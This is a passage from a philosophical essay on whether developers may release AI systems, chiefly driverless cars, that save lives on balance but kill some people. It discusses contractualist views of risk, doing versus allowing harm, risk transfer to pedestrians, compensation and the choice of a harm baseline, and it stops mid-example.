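In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues instead that we should discount a harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, rather than by the chance that any particular person will. Somebody in California is certain to die, so the complaint against the dust has the full weight of a death. Otsuka thinks this remains true if a truly random process, such as a giant roulette wheel, picks the victim, and even if there is no fact about who the victim would have been.

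Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve make a related argument, under the slogan "decide as you would with full information". The risky vaccine seems to be in every child's interest only because nobody knows which children it will fail. Ann's guardian would refuse it if they knew it would fail her. We already know that full information would reveal some children like Ann, so it shouldn't matter much that all the parents would agree to the vaccine without knowing which children those are.

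Steuwer illustrates their point well with a smaller case. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which and must give both the same treatment. The doctor knows that whatever helps one will harm the other, and shouldn't pretend there is no conflict, even though the two patients, judged by their names, have identical prospects and seem to want the same thing.

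Steuwer also points out that this reply works only if there is already a fact for the information to reveal. If the risky vaccine fails through a truly random process, even someone who knew everything about Ann's body could say only that she had a 0.1% chance of dying, and her guardian would still accept the vaccine.

Otsuka's proposal has difficulties with numbers too. Compare three ways of exposing forty million people to a one-in-forty-million risk of death:

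| Source of the risk | Chance that someone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A roulette wheel that kills exactly one person | 100% | 1 |
| A separate, independent gun aimed at each person | 63% | 1 |
| A gas that either kills everyone or kills nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

If we discount only by the chance that someone dies, the gas is hardly objectionable, although it has the same expected death toll as the wheel. That would be a strange result for AI systems, since a whole fleet of cars may share one software fault. A tiny chance of a fault that killed thousands in a day would count for much less than a steady series of separate crashes with the same expected number of deaths. Otsuka avoids this by counting expected harm when nobody knows how many people will be hurt. Steuwer objects that this adds together many tiny complaints, which contractualists refused to do for the World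 Cup viewers.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that ex post contractualists shouldn't try to treat equal expected losses equally. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because you owe a justification to people who exist, and there may be nobody in the box. But by the same reasoning, it seems you should destroy the box even if it might contain a hundred people, and Zameska accepts that some readers will take this as an argument against contractualism. The distinction between people who exist and people who might not makes little difference to driverless cars, since the people already on the roads certainly exist.

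### Hidden addition

Rüger objects to Frick more directly, arguing that the ex ante view adds up harms after all. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurements that lower their quality of life from 10 to 9.5.

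If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her, because she would lose 10 points and nobody else would lose more than half a point. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person in the ordinary box die to spare 25 people a much smaller harm.

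On Rüger's scores, the two options are equal with 20 people behind the heavy glass, and with fewer than 20 you should save the person in the ordinary box. Frick accepts that the numbers matter, but only because they change each person's own odds, which isn't the same as adding up complaints. Rüger finds this unconvincing, because the harm to any one disfigured hostage stays the same however many others there are.

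I think Rüger has shown that the ex ante view protects people from being outweighed only while the decision-maker can tell them apart.

 

This matters for products, because a company choosing whether to release something almost never can.

### Justifying each stage

An ex ante contractualist also has to deal with policies that improve everyone's odds by sacrificing a few people chosen at random. Suppose a government picked a few citizens by lot and forced them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. The research might help so many people that the policy was in everyone's interest before the lots were drawn, but almost nobody thinks that would make it right.

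As Suikkanen explains it, Frick answers by breaking a policy into the separate actions that people take to carry it out. Each action must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. The lottery may pass this test, but the experiments don't, because by the time a doctor straps down an unwilling subject, that person faces certain harm, and the good odds they had before the lottery can't justify it. The risky vaccine passes at every stage, because each child still has a 99.9% chance when the nurse gives the injection.

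Steuwer applies the same test to a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the rest stayed safe. Each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to one in two, but the plan was rejected. Once the lots were drawn, a commander would have had to order particular pilots to certain death.

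Under this test, a developer's justification at launch doesn't last forever, because keeping a system on sale is a new decision. If a company learns in June that its cars often fail to detect wheelchair users at dusk, it has to justify keeping the cars on the road in July to them, based on what it knows in July. Their good prospects in January, when nobody knew of the fault, are no longer relevant.

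### Concentrated risks and open questions

Two other defences of favouring identified victims don't depend on contractualism. Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, argues that it matters how concentrated a risk is. In the earlier example of five women in danger, Alice is certain to die without help, while each of the other four has a three-in-four chance of surviving anyway. Daniels thinks this is a reason to save Alice, and one that gets stronger as the other risk is spread among more people.

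According to the argument, a chance of survival is valuable in itself, and we should share it out fairly. Caspar Hare objects that people want to live, and that someone who dies is not much better off for having had good odds.

Żuradzki adds a case in which Daniels's principle backfires. Five men will die unless a rescuer acts. The rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, without knowing in advance which of the four it would be. Saving Anthony gives the others no chance, while the alternative gives each of them a one-in-four chance. Sharing out chances fairly therefore favours the four, which means letting Anthony, the identified man, die.

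Hare's own defence consists of two rules. Other things being equal, it is better to do something very good for one person than something fairly good for each of several people, and better to do something fairly bad to each of several people than something very bad to one.

These rules favour Alice if pure chance would decide which of the other four women died. Saving Alice is very good for her, but saving the others is not very good for any one of them, because there is no fact about which of them would otherwise have died. The rescuer only raises each woman's chance of survival from 75% to 100%. The second rule also favours Anthony, since saving him lowers each of the other men's chances of survival by only 25 percentage points, while abandoning him means he dies.

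There may be no fact about who would have died. Steuwer, drawing on Hare, explains this with a coin that nobody tossed. A tiny difference in the force of the toss would have changed the result, and nothing about the actual world settles exactly how hard someone would have tossed it. The coin would have had a 50% probability of landing heads, but there is no fact about whether it would have done so, even for a better-informed observer to discover.

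Hare's rules support Frick's verdicts on the vaccines, but for different reasons. If the risky vaccine fails by pure chance, choosing the sure vaccine over it rescues no particular child and only removes a small risk from each of a million children. Choosing the sure vaccine over the gene vaccine rescues 1,000 particular children. Żuradzki thinks it is arbitrary for so much to depend on whether a vaccine fails by chance or because of a gene.

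The rules are also weak, as Hare intends. He holds that we have a stronger obligation to help two merely statistical people than one identified person. The rules can break a tie, but there would be no tie if a developer could show that its system saved thousands of lives on balance.

### How much weight can a name carry?

Frick gives identification much more weight than Hare does. In one example, a miner is trapped underground, and rescuing him would use up money that could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick thinks the money should go to the rescue, because the trapped miner faces near-certain death and no other miner has nearly as strong a claim.

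If there were a million other miners, the safety work would be expected to save 20,000 lives, but the trapped miner would still have the strongest individual claim. Frick concedes that it would be wrong to rescue him instead of doing the safety work. He says that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that a great loss of life can override it. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could make the same argument whenever their theory gives an unwelcome answer, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Frick's theory.

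Żuradzki asks what it means to identify someone. In the laboratory game described earlier, people gave more to a recipient whose number they had already drawn, though they knew nothing else about that person. An official learns just as little of importance from a surname, an identity number or a genotype. If knowing a number isn't a reason to save one person instead of two, it is unclear what further detail would be. Seeing someone's face may change how the official feels, but Żuradzki doubts it should change a public decision.

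Steuwer's alternative avoids this problem because it depends on whether a victim's fate is already fixed, not on whether anyone knows the victim's name. The Californian with the genetic predisposition is one definite person, who is certain to die if the government releases the dust. A president could address an apology to that person without knowing who it was. If a roulette wheel will pick the victim, the president has nobody to apologize to before it spins, because the victim could still be anyone. Steuwer calls the first kind of victim doomed and the second luckless, and discounts only the complaints of the luckless.

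On this view, in the dust case the government should spare the Californian and take Bob's leg, but it may use the roulette wheel. The view also gives the answer Rüger wants about the hostages, since someone is already sitting in the ordinary box. Steuwer counts traffic deaths as luckless. Even if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, this morning's facts about people, cars and decisions don't determine who will die on the road tonight.

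However, Steuwer still gives statistical deaths less weight than many people would accept. If the wheel killed ten people instead of one, each Californian's risk would be one in four million, and Steuwer would still be inclined to save Bob's leg. Steuwer allows that above some number of deaths, the total must take priority.

Francis (2024) finds that kind of result unacceptable in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Suppose you can save either Ted, a Californian, or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, but Francis thinks it plainly wrong to save Ted. Because the harm risked is death, even a small risk of it should always count against someone else's certain death, and enough such risks can outweigh that death. But one person's small risk isn't serious enough to cancel other people's lesser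 claims. Otherwise nobody would be allowed to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, since every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk.

Francis accepts the uncomfortable consequence that preventing enough migraines can be more important than preventing the death of one randomly chosen person. To make this easier to believe, Francis considers the screens on the backs of aircraft seats. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and if pollution is proportional to spending, making these screens accounts for roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people conclude that airlines must do without them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if making the screens instead poisoned several known people with a rare allergy each year.

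Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions of contractualism by letting people object both to what happened to them and to the risk they faced. A child given the sure vaccine can complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced a 100% risk of it, while a child killed by the virus after the risky vaccine can complain of death and of a 0.1% risk of it. If risk is given enough weight, the risky vaccine is the justified choice. But Suikkanen says we can set that weight to match whatever verdicts turn out to be right, so we can't use the theory to find out which verdicts those are.

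### A release that is certain to kill someone

Suppose driverless cars, like those in Lin's example, would halve everyone's yearly risk of dying on the road but would certainly kill some people. On the aggregative view, their maker should release them. Frick would agree, because the release improves each person's prospects. Steuwer would too, because the victims are luckless, and so would Francis, because nobody has an overall claim against a change that lowers their own risk.

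Even an ex post contractualist can accept this release. In the vaccination case, the strongest complaint on one side was about a death, and on the other about a paralysed leg. Here people die either way, so the strongest complaint against withholding the cars is as strong as the strongest against releasing them. If the number of deaths can decide between equally strong complaints, the cars should be released, because fewer people die that way. This argument doesn't address whether killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, or whether the maker could have released a safer version.

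So premise 2 matters less to this release than it first appears. Even philosophers who prioritize identified people do so only when the decision-maker can identify them in time, and a crash victim is identified too late.

The theories lead to different conclusions when a product's main benefit is less important than saving lives. Suppose an AI assistant saves each of 100 million people an hour a week and will kill one of them at random. Each user runs a one-in-100-million risk, far smaller than the risks many people take to save an hour. Frick and Francis could approve. An ex post contractualist could not, because no user's lost hours compare with a death. A developer who defends such a product by its total benefits therefore relies on a much more disputed argument than a developer who can show that releasing a product reduces deaths.

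A justification based on chances may also leave the victim's family with too little. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it is hard to explain under ex ante contractualism why people harmed by useful but risky activities should receive compensation. If the company did what was in the victim's interest at the time, what it has to make up for is not obvious, yet most people would think it owed the family something.

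### Choosing not to know who is at risk

The ex ante view seems to give people a reason to avoid learning who will be harmed. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested all million children and found 1,000 for whom the gene vaccine will fail, but that a computer fault has lost the names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, just as with the risky vaccine, so Frick must allow the gene vaccine. If a technician recovers the names, using the vaccine becomes wrong on Frick's view, even though the same children die in both cases. An unscrupulous company that wanted to use such a vaccine would therefore have a reason not to recover the names.

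Rüger thinks recovering the names should change nothing. Suppose a second gene vaccine would fail for a different 1,000 children, whose names are still unknown. Switching to it would only move the deaths from one group of children to another, and the doctors' only reason would be that they knew the first group's names.

According to Frick, decision-makers may appeal to their lack of information only "given justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend". They would have to treat the 1,000 as identified if a test for the gene were simple and free, but they could go ahead without the test if it were extremely expensive.

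Żuradzki notes that these two descriptions don't seem to cover every test. He also worries that the right choice could depend on new technology, or on how keen an official is to find out who the victims are. The dependence on technology seems acceptable, since people generally expect more care from someone who can take it easily. An official's reluctance to find out is no excuse under Frick's standard, which concerns what others can reasonably expect of the official. But the standard leaves a company room to argue that any inconvenient test cost too much.

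On Steuwer's view, the company gains nothing by leaving the names unread. The doomed children have their full complaints whether or not anyone knows who they are, and they also have them if we decide as though fully informed. But in Rüger's example the doctors know that 1,000 such children exist. A developer that never tests its cars around wheelchairs doesn't know whether there is a problem, so it knows of no complaint to weigh. Steuwer's theory can help wheelchair users only if we add a duty to investigate.

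The best argument for such a duty is that developers usually have more options than the doctors. The doctors can make only one vaccine, so learning the children's names can help those children only if all the others lose the use of a leg. A carmaker that finds a fault can often retrain the system, add a sensor or keep the cars off certain streets, which protects the people at risk and places little burden on anyone else. Even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths should then want the test, if its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

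Skipping the test also undermines the claim that everyone's risk has fallen. The average risk to road users can fall by half while the risk to wheelchair users doubles, and a company that has never measured the two separately can't tell whether this has happened.

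## Harm caused to some and harm prevented for others

So far a death has counted the same whether a driverless car causes it or would have prevented it. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. If they are right, a developer can't simply subtract the number of people its cars kill from the number they save. That would cast doubt on premise 3 of the net harm reduction argument, that harm caused to some may be offset by harm prevented for others.

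Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Philippa Foot's influential version, in which someone does harm by starting a chain of events that ends in harm, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. Someone who fails to stop the chain, or removes an obstacle to it, only allows harm. Foot thought that doing harm needs more justification because people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to be helped. Warren Quinn added that if others could kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community.

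James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it has no moral weight. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. Quinn could agree, because neither man has any justification. The distinction affects how much justification an act needs, so it matters when there are reasons for the act, as there are for releasing a car that saves lives.

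### On which side a release falls

A developer who withholds a safer car allows the deaths it would have prevented. It is harder to say whether a developer who releases the car causes or allows the deaths that follow, because the answer can differ from crash to crash.

If a driverless car runs into a pedestrian, its maker seems to have done harm, although nobody from the company was there. Quinn says we do harm when our most direct contribution to it is an action, whether our own or that of some object. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track, but lets it go on to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train is acting on his behalf. A car running its maker's software looks similar. The philosopher Fiona Woollard is more cautious. She thinks the way the distinction between doing and allowing harm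 applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that don't exist yet.

If a driver-assistance system fails to brake for someone the human driver is about to hit, the maker only allows the harm. A system that steers so well that drivers stop watching the road falls between allowing harm and doing it, because it removes a safeguard, the driver's own attention. Foot would count this as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat the removal of a safeguard as a third category. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid it than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

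Driverless cars can harm people who would have died anyway, just as an officer who tortures a prisoner to death has killed the prisoner even if a colleague would otherwise have done it. In Lin's example, 16,000 people die on the roads after driverless cars arrive, and 4,000 of them would have lived without the cars. If driverless cars ran over all 16,000, they killed 16,000 people, although only 4,000 are worse off because of the release. The families of the other 12,000 can still complain if a fault in the car caused the crash.

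### A surgeon, a vaccine and a car

Doing harm isn't always wrong. In the best-known trolley case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander is permitted to turn it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised this version, later decided that people who wouldn't turn the trolley onto themselves are not permitted to turn it onto a stranger.

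Almost nobody would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) recounts Foot's comparison of this surgeon with a doctor who has one large dose of a drug. The doctor can give it all to one patient or divide it among five, and is morally permitted to let the one die to save the five.

A critic of driverless cars might compare their makers to the surgeon, while a developer would prefer to compare the cars to a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect. The table compares the surgeon and the vaccine with a driverless car that hits someone a human driver would have missed.

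| | Surgeon | Vaccine | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend the harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does harming the victim help the others? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the victim agree to the risk? | No | Usually | Passengers did, but pedestrians didn't |
| Did the victim stand to benefit? | No | Yes | Only if the cars lowered the victim's own risk |
| Could the others have benefited without this death? | No | Not if nobody could predict the side effect | Often |

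The comparison with the surgeon fails because the surgeon's plan depends on the victim. If the healthy patient got up and left, the five would die. Driverless cars would save the same people even if the pedestrian had stepped back onto the kerb in time.

The comparison with the vaccine is better, but it still makes the case for releasing driverless cars look stronger than it is. People offered a vaccine, or their parents, can usually refuse it, and those who take it get some protection in return for the risk. Passengers in a driverless car are in much the same position. Pedestrians have no practical way to refuse, and they benefit only if the cars are safer for them.

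The last row works differently, because having no other way to save the five doesn't excuse the surgeon. But if nobody intended the harm or used the victim, it matters a great deal whether someone could have prevented it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car's fuel tank. Designers have tried every position for it, and each one causes some accidents and prevents others. Someone who burns to death because of a reasonable choice among those positions is a victim of a real trade-off.

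Many failures cause harm that isn't needed to prevent harm to others. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes her as the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Koopman and Widen list three technical causes: defects in the tracking software, an assumption that pedestrians would cross only at official crosswalks, and the disabling of the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking. None of these seems to have been necessary to save lives elsewhere.

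### When everyone's risk falls

Lin worried that driverless cars would trade some people's lives for others'. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this objection would be very powerful if it were true, because a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights to benefit others, however large the benefit. They answer it much as ex ante contractualists would, by looking at the risks people face when the decision is made.

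One argument compares driverless cars to a windshield glued in place by the manufacturer. The windshield makes travel safer, though it might occasionally delay a rescue by a few moments and cause someone to bleed to death. Before the crash, that person was still better off in a car with such a windshield. By the same reasoning, driverless cars don't sacrifice anyone if they lower everyone's risk.

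Barry and Garrett Cullity make a related distinction in *Another Shake of the Bag*. In their example, someone will draw a ball from a bag to decide who suffers a harm. Shaking the bag first may well change who loses, but it doesn't worsen anyone's prospects. Driverless cars that halved everyone's risk may well change who is harmed too, but they would also improve everyone's prospects.

This distinction also helps answer an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. They argue that if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should do as little as possible, since almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm needs extra justification only when the act raises somebody's risk of harm beforehand.

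But lowering everyone's risk isn't enough to justify killing people, as the example of medical experiments on citizens chosen by lot showed. Hübner and White discuss John Harris's "survival lottery", in which everyone has a number. Whenever a healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer picks a number and doctors kill the person who has it. Everyone's prospects improve, because everyone is more likely to receive an organ than to lose their life, yet most people find the lottery monstrous. The doctors use their victims as the surgeon does, and, as in the experiments, a doctor has to harm a particular person.

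Ordinary crashes have neither feature, but a maker could program a car so that its crashes were more like the lottery. Nyholm cites Frances Kamm's 1996 example of a self-driving ambulance, which designers could program to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians. If the ambulance saved more people than it hit, it might lower everyone's risk of death, but its designers would have decided in advance that it should run people down. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge in a footnote that some programmed crash reactions might use people as a means. Their argument works for accidents but would need more support to cover a vehicle like Kamm's ambulance.

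### When one group's risk rises

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's answer also depends on no identifiable group facing a higher risk. Pedestrians would be such a group if, for example, driverless cars cut the yearly risk to car occupants from 100 deaths per million to 50 but raised the risk to pedestrians from 100 per million to 150.

| | Number of people | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
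| Car occupants | 10 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pedestrians | 1 million | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 11 million | 1,100 | 650 |

The cars save 450 lives a year on balance, but they raise every pedestrian's risk by half. Their maker could still truthfully say that the average risk had fallen by 41%. The transport researcher Noah Goodall, whom Koopman and Widen quote, gives a similar example in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thinks this "may not be acceptable", despite the 900 lives saved.

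It's hard to say what is wrong with the trade. Each pedestrian's yearly risk goes up by 50 in a million, and each occupant's goes down by the same amount, so no individual pedestrian has more at stake than an individual occupant. If we then decide by the number of people affected, we should favor the occupants. The cars save 500 occupants and kill 50 more pedestrians, so someone who weighs deaths against each other but objects because the cars cause the pedestrians' deaths must count a death caused as at least ten times as bad as a death not prevented.

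Who the pedestrians are also matters, because most people who ride in cars also walk. Someone who belonged to both groups, and bore the full risk of each, would face a 200-in-a-million risk of death before and after the cars are introduced. The clear losers are people who walk but never ride, perhaps because they can't afford to. They face the extra danger from the cars and get none of the extra safety.

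In Koopman and Widen's more extreme school-bus case, deaths halve but every victim is a child. With Lin's figures, 16,000 children would die each year. If 20 million children took the bus, each would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,250, while everyone else would escape a risk of only about 1 in 10,000. Each child has much more at stake than anyone who benefits, so the children have a strong complaint even if we give no extra weight to harm that the cars cause.

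In another of their hypotheticals, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but driverless cars rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining deaths. No group is worse off than before, so this isn't a risk transfer. People would still object, because the maker could have programmed the cars to stop.

Aggregationists can answer objections about risk transfer by pointing out that, in the worked example, refusing the cars means 450 more people die every year. The old distribution of risk is also not special, since it is largely an accident of how people built cars and streets. Derek Parfit argued that the mere fact that a threat is heading towards one group gives us no reason not to redirect it at another. Kamm replies with a trolley that is heading for five people and could be turned onto five others. Turning it would clearly be wrong, so there must be some reason not to redirect a threat, though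 that reason may be too weak to outweigh 450 lives.

Now suppose the maker could program the cars to drive more slowly near pedestrians, which would keep pedestrians' risk at 100 per million but lower occupants' risk only to 60. Total deaths would be 700 instead of 650. Koopman and Widen would probably prefer this version, since they want makers to minimize or eliminate risk transfer even if that "arguably limits the potential safety benefit". Aggregationists would call it a decision to let 50 more people die each year, and that number is correct. Still, this version saves 400 lives compared with having no driverless cars, without raising anyone's risk. Avoiding any increase in risk seems worth a good deal, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it is worth 50 lives.

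### Who should bear the risk

One reason to protect pedestrians is that they didn't put the cars on the road. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, develops this idea with a story in which three young men racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can either hit them or swerve onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver shouldn't swerve, even though one death is better than three, because the three men's recklessness created the danger. If they had instead been marathon runners who had followed misleading signs into traffic, they couldn't have known about the danger, and the driver should swerve.

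Kauppinen says that the racers are liable to harm, meaning they have lost their right not to bear it, whether or not they deserve it. Even the careful owner of a driverless car is slightly liable, because they chose to send a heavy machine out among other people. So if a crash is unavoidable, the car should be more likely to endanger its user than someone sunbathing in a park. Since the user's liability is small, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, perhaps putting the user at risk four times out of five.

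Some experts on autonomous vehicles reason similarly. In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study, eight of them wouldn't change their answer to one dilemma, however many lives were at stake. One explained that the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and the person walking beside the road hadn't.

Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule that doesn't require a car to judge anyone's responsibility. Once harm looks likely, the car may try to reduce it, but may not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger. For example, a car about to hit a tree may not run over a pedestrian to save several passengers.

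Kauppinen's argument is about how cars should steer in a crash, but it also bears on whether to release them. In the worked example, people who choose the cars become safer, while some of the harm falls on people who don't. Kauppinen warns that automated traffic would save lives but "not necessarily save the right lives". But occupants include children and people who can't get to work any other way, and on Kauppinen's account people aren't liable if avoiding the risk would have been too great a burden. Kauppinen also accepts that some violations of rights may be tolerable if they are rare and the benefits are large enough.

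### Offsetting one risk with another

Someone who flies and then pays to have trees planted causes some harm and prevents some. Barry and Cullity (2021) think that an act that imposes too much risk can sometimes become permissible if the same person also reduces risk by the same amount. They are more favourable to "sequestering", as when trees take carbon back out of the air, than to "forestalling", as when a traveller pays someone else to emit less. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters so much.

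A carmaker faces a similar choice. In the worked example, it could save 50 lives by paying for safer crossings, which would bring pedestrians' risk back to 100 per million. Or it could save 50 car occupants by putting guardrails on country roads. Total deaths would fall to 600 either way, but only the crossings would help the people whom the cars had put in more danger. If the carmaker has a duty to pedestrians not to raise their risk, it can't fulfil that duty by protecting other people.

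*Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, a reply to the philosopher Luke Elson's defence of offsetting, suggests that a delay between the emission and the offset can itself increase risk. The delay between harm and benefit is much longer if a developer releases cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers, on the grounds that experience will make later versions safer. Koopman and Widen describe this as a risk transfer from present road users to future ones. People killed in the early years can't share in the later benefit, which may never arrive.

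A developer can also take credit for a benefit that it could have provided without the harm. Koopman and Widen imagine cars with 10% fewer deaths than average, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking. These cars are more dangerous with the computer driver on than with a person driving. The deaths prevented by the braking can't justify the computer driver, because the maker could sell the cars with the braking alone.

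They make the general point that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". That is right about a person who saves lives and then kills someone in a separate act, because the rescues didn't require the killing. But a surgeon whose operation saves 999 patients in every thousand and kills one isn't using past rescues to excuse a death. A driverless car's maker is like this surgeon only if the crash came from a risk the maker could not reasonably have removed.

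### What victims are owed

A developer can be right to release a system and still have duties to the people it harms and their families. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the users of driverless cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all of them impose much the same risk on others and the one whose car hits somebody is merely unlucky. In the worked example, paying $5 million to the family of each of the 150 dead pedestrians would cost each of the 10 million occupants $75 a year. People who benefit from a dangerous activity should pay for the damage it does, which also helps to explain why a company may owe compensation for a risk it was right to impose. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would still hold a manufacturer liable for knowingly selling a car with a major safety defect because fixing it was too expensive.

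Besides money, families need to know what the car detected, what it did, and whether the company already knew about the problem. An honest answer also protects other people from unfair blame. After Herzberg's death, investigators found that Uber's test driver hadn't been watching the road and that the company's safety culture had profound deficiencies. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal, and Uber faced no criminal charges. Koopman and Widen use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a kind of defamation to publicly blame someone for a death they had no real chance to prevent.

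A company that learns of a deadly fault in its cars also has to repair it. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. The philosopher Nathan Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning, although ordinarily we should save five people instead of one. If that's right, the company should fix the fault before working on a new feature, even if the feature would save somewhat more lives. But the poisoner must not run over an innocent person on the way to give the warning. Similarly, the company shouldn't rush out a software update that protects one group by endangering another.

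The appropriate apology depends on whether anyone was at fault. Thomas Nagel describes a careful driver who kills a child running out from behind parked cars. The driver will feel terrible but has no reason for self-reproach. A company's leaders can express that kind of regret for an unavoidable death without admitting to a wrong. If the failure was avoidable, they should also say what they did wrong.

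A company can't answer every question about its product by citing the lives the product saves. After the Autopilot death in 2016, a reporter asked Musk why he hadn't considered the crash important enough to disclose when it happened. As Lin recounts in *Tesla Autopilot Crash*, Musk replied that Autopilot could have saved about half a million people a year if everyone had had it, and told the reporter to "do the bloody math". Even if the figure was right, Musk hadn't explained why Tesla waited to tell the public.

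The number of lives saved is relevant if a family asks why the cars were on the road. If the cars had also lowered the victim's own risk, the company can say so, which is a better answer than saying that they helped other people. It couldn't truthfully say this to the family of a pedestrian in the worked example. The number of lives saved also doesn't explain why a particular car failed to brake. If the family asks why the company hasn't changed the braking system since, the company needs to show how many deaths that change would cause, which can't be determined from the total number of lives its cars save.

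## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

A family who asks why a car failed to brake is comparing it with a car that would have braked. When the company estimates lives saved, it usually compares the car with an average human driver. Both comparisons can be accurate, because "less harm" has no definite meaning until someone names a baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether premise 1 of the net harm reduction argument is true. It also matters to premise 4, that a positive balance is enough, because a release that is better than one baseline may still be worse than another option the developer could easily have chosen.

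### Harm as a difference between outcomes

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, a decision harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) expresses this as a formula and uses it to study what an AI system believes about the harm it does. The formula applies equally well to a company's decisions.

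Let Y be 1 if a person survives and 0 if they die. Y(d₁) is the outcome if a company takes a decision d₁, such as releasing a car, and Y(d₀) is the outcome under a default decision d₀. The expected harm of d₁ is

E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d₁)}]

where E stands for the expected value. The part inside the square brackets is 1 for someone who would have lived under the default but dies under the decision, and 0 for everyone else. Someone whom the decision saves counts as 0 rather than −1, so one person's rescue never cancels another's death. The net harm reduction argument uses the plain average of Y(d₀) − Y(d₁), in which rescues do cancel deaths. In Lin's example, the formula counts 4,000 people harmed, while the net figure is 16,000 lives saved.

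Total deaths show only a release's net effect, so they don't show how many people it harmed. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, call the share of people made worse off the "fraction negatively affected". Even a randomised trial can't measure this share exactly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Breaking deaths down by group can set a minimum. In the earlier example, pedestrian deaths rose from 100 to 150, so the cars must have harmed at least 50 pedestrians.

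The formula can't be applied until someone chooses the baseline d₀, and that choice can change who counts as harmed. If McGee would have hit the parked SUV even without Autopilot, Tesla's sale of the car did not harm Benavides Leon compared with selling the same car without Autopilot, but it did harm her compared with selling a car that would have braked for the SUV.

The default has to be something the company could defend doing, and the formula doesn't specify what that is. It can't simply be whatever would otherwise have happened, because that depends partly on the company's own plans. A company that had intended to sell cars with no pedestrian detection could then install a poor detector and count every pedestrian it detected as a life saved.

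### Five baselines for one taxi service

Suppose a company wants to launch a driverless taxi service that would carry passengers 10 billion miles a year. Its crashes would kill 80 people a year, or 8 per billion miles. Suppose also that average human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, careful and competent drivers cause 5, and buses and trains cause 2. Without the service, the passengers would travel 7 billion of those miles in cars with average human drivers and 3 billion by bus and train.

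The company also knows that its software often misjudges cyclists, a fault that accounts for 20 of the 80 deaths. A rival is ready to run the same service with cars that would kill 100 people a year.

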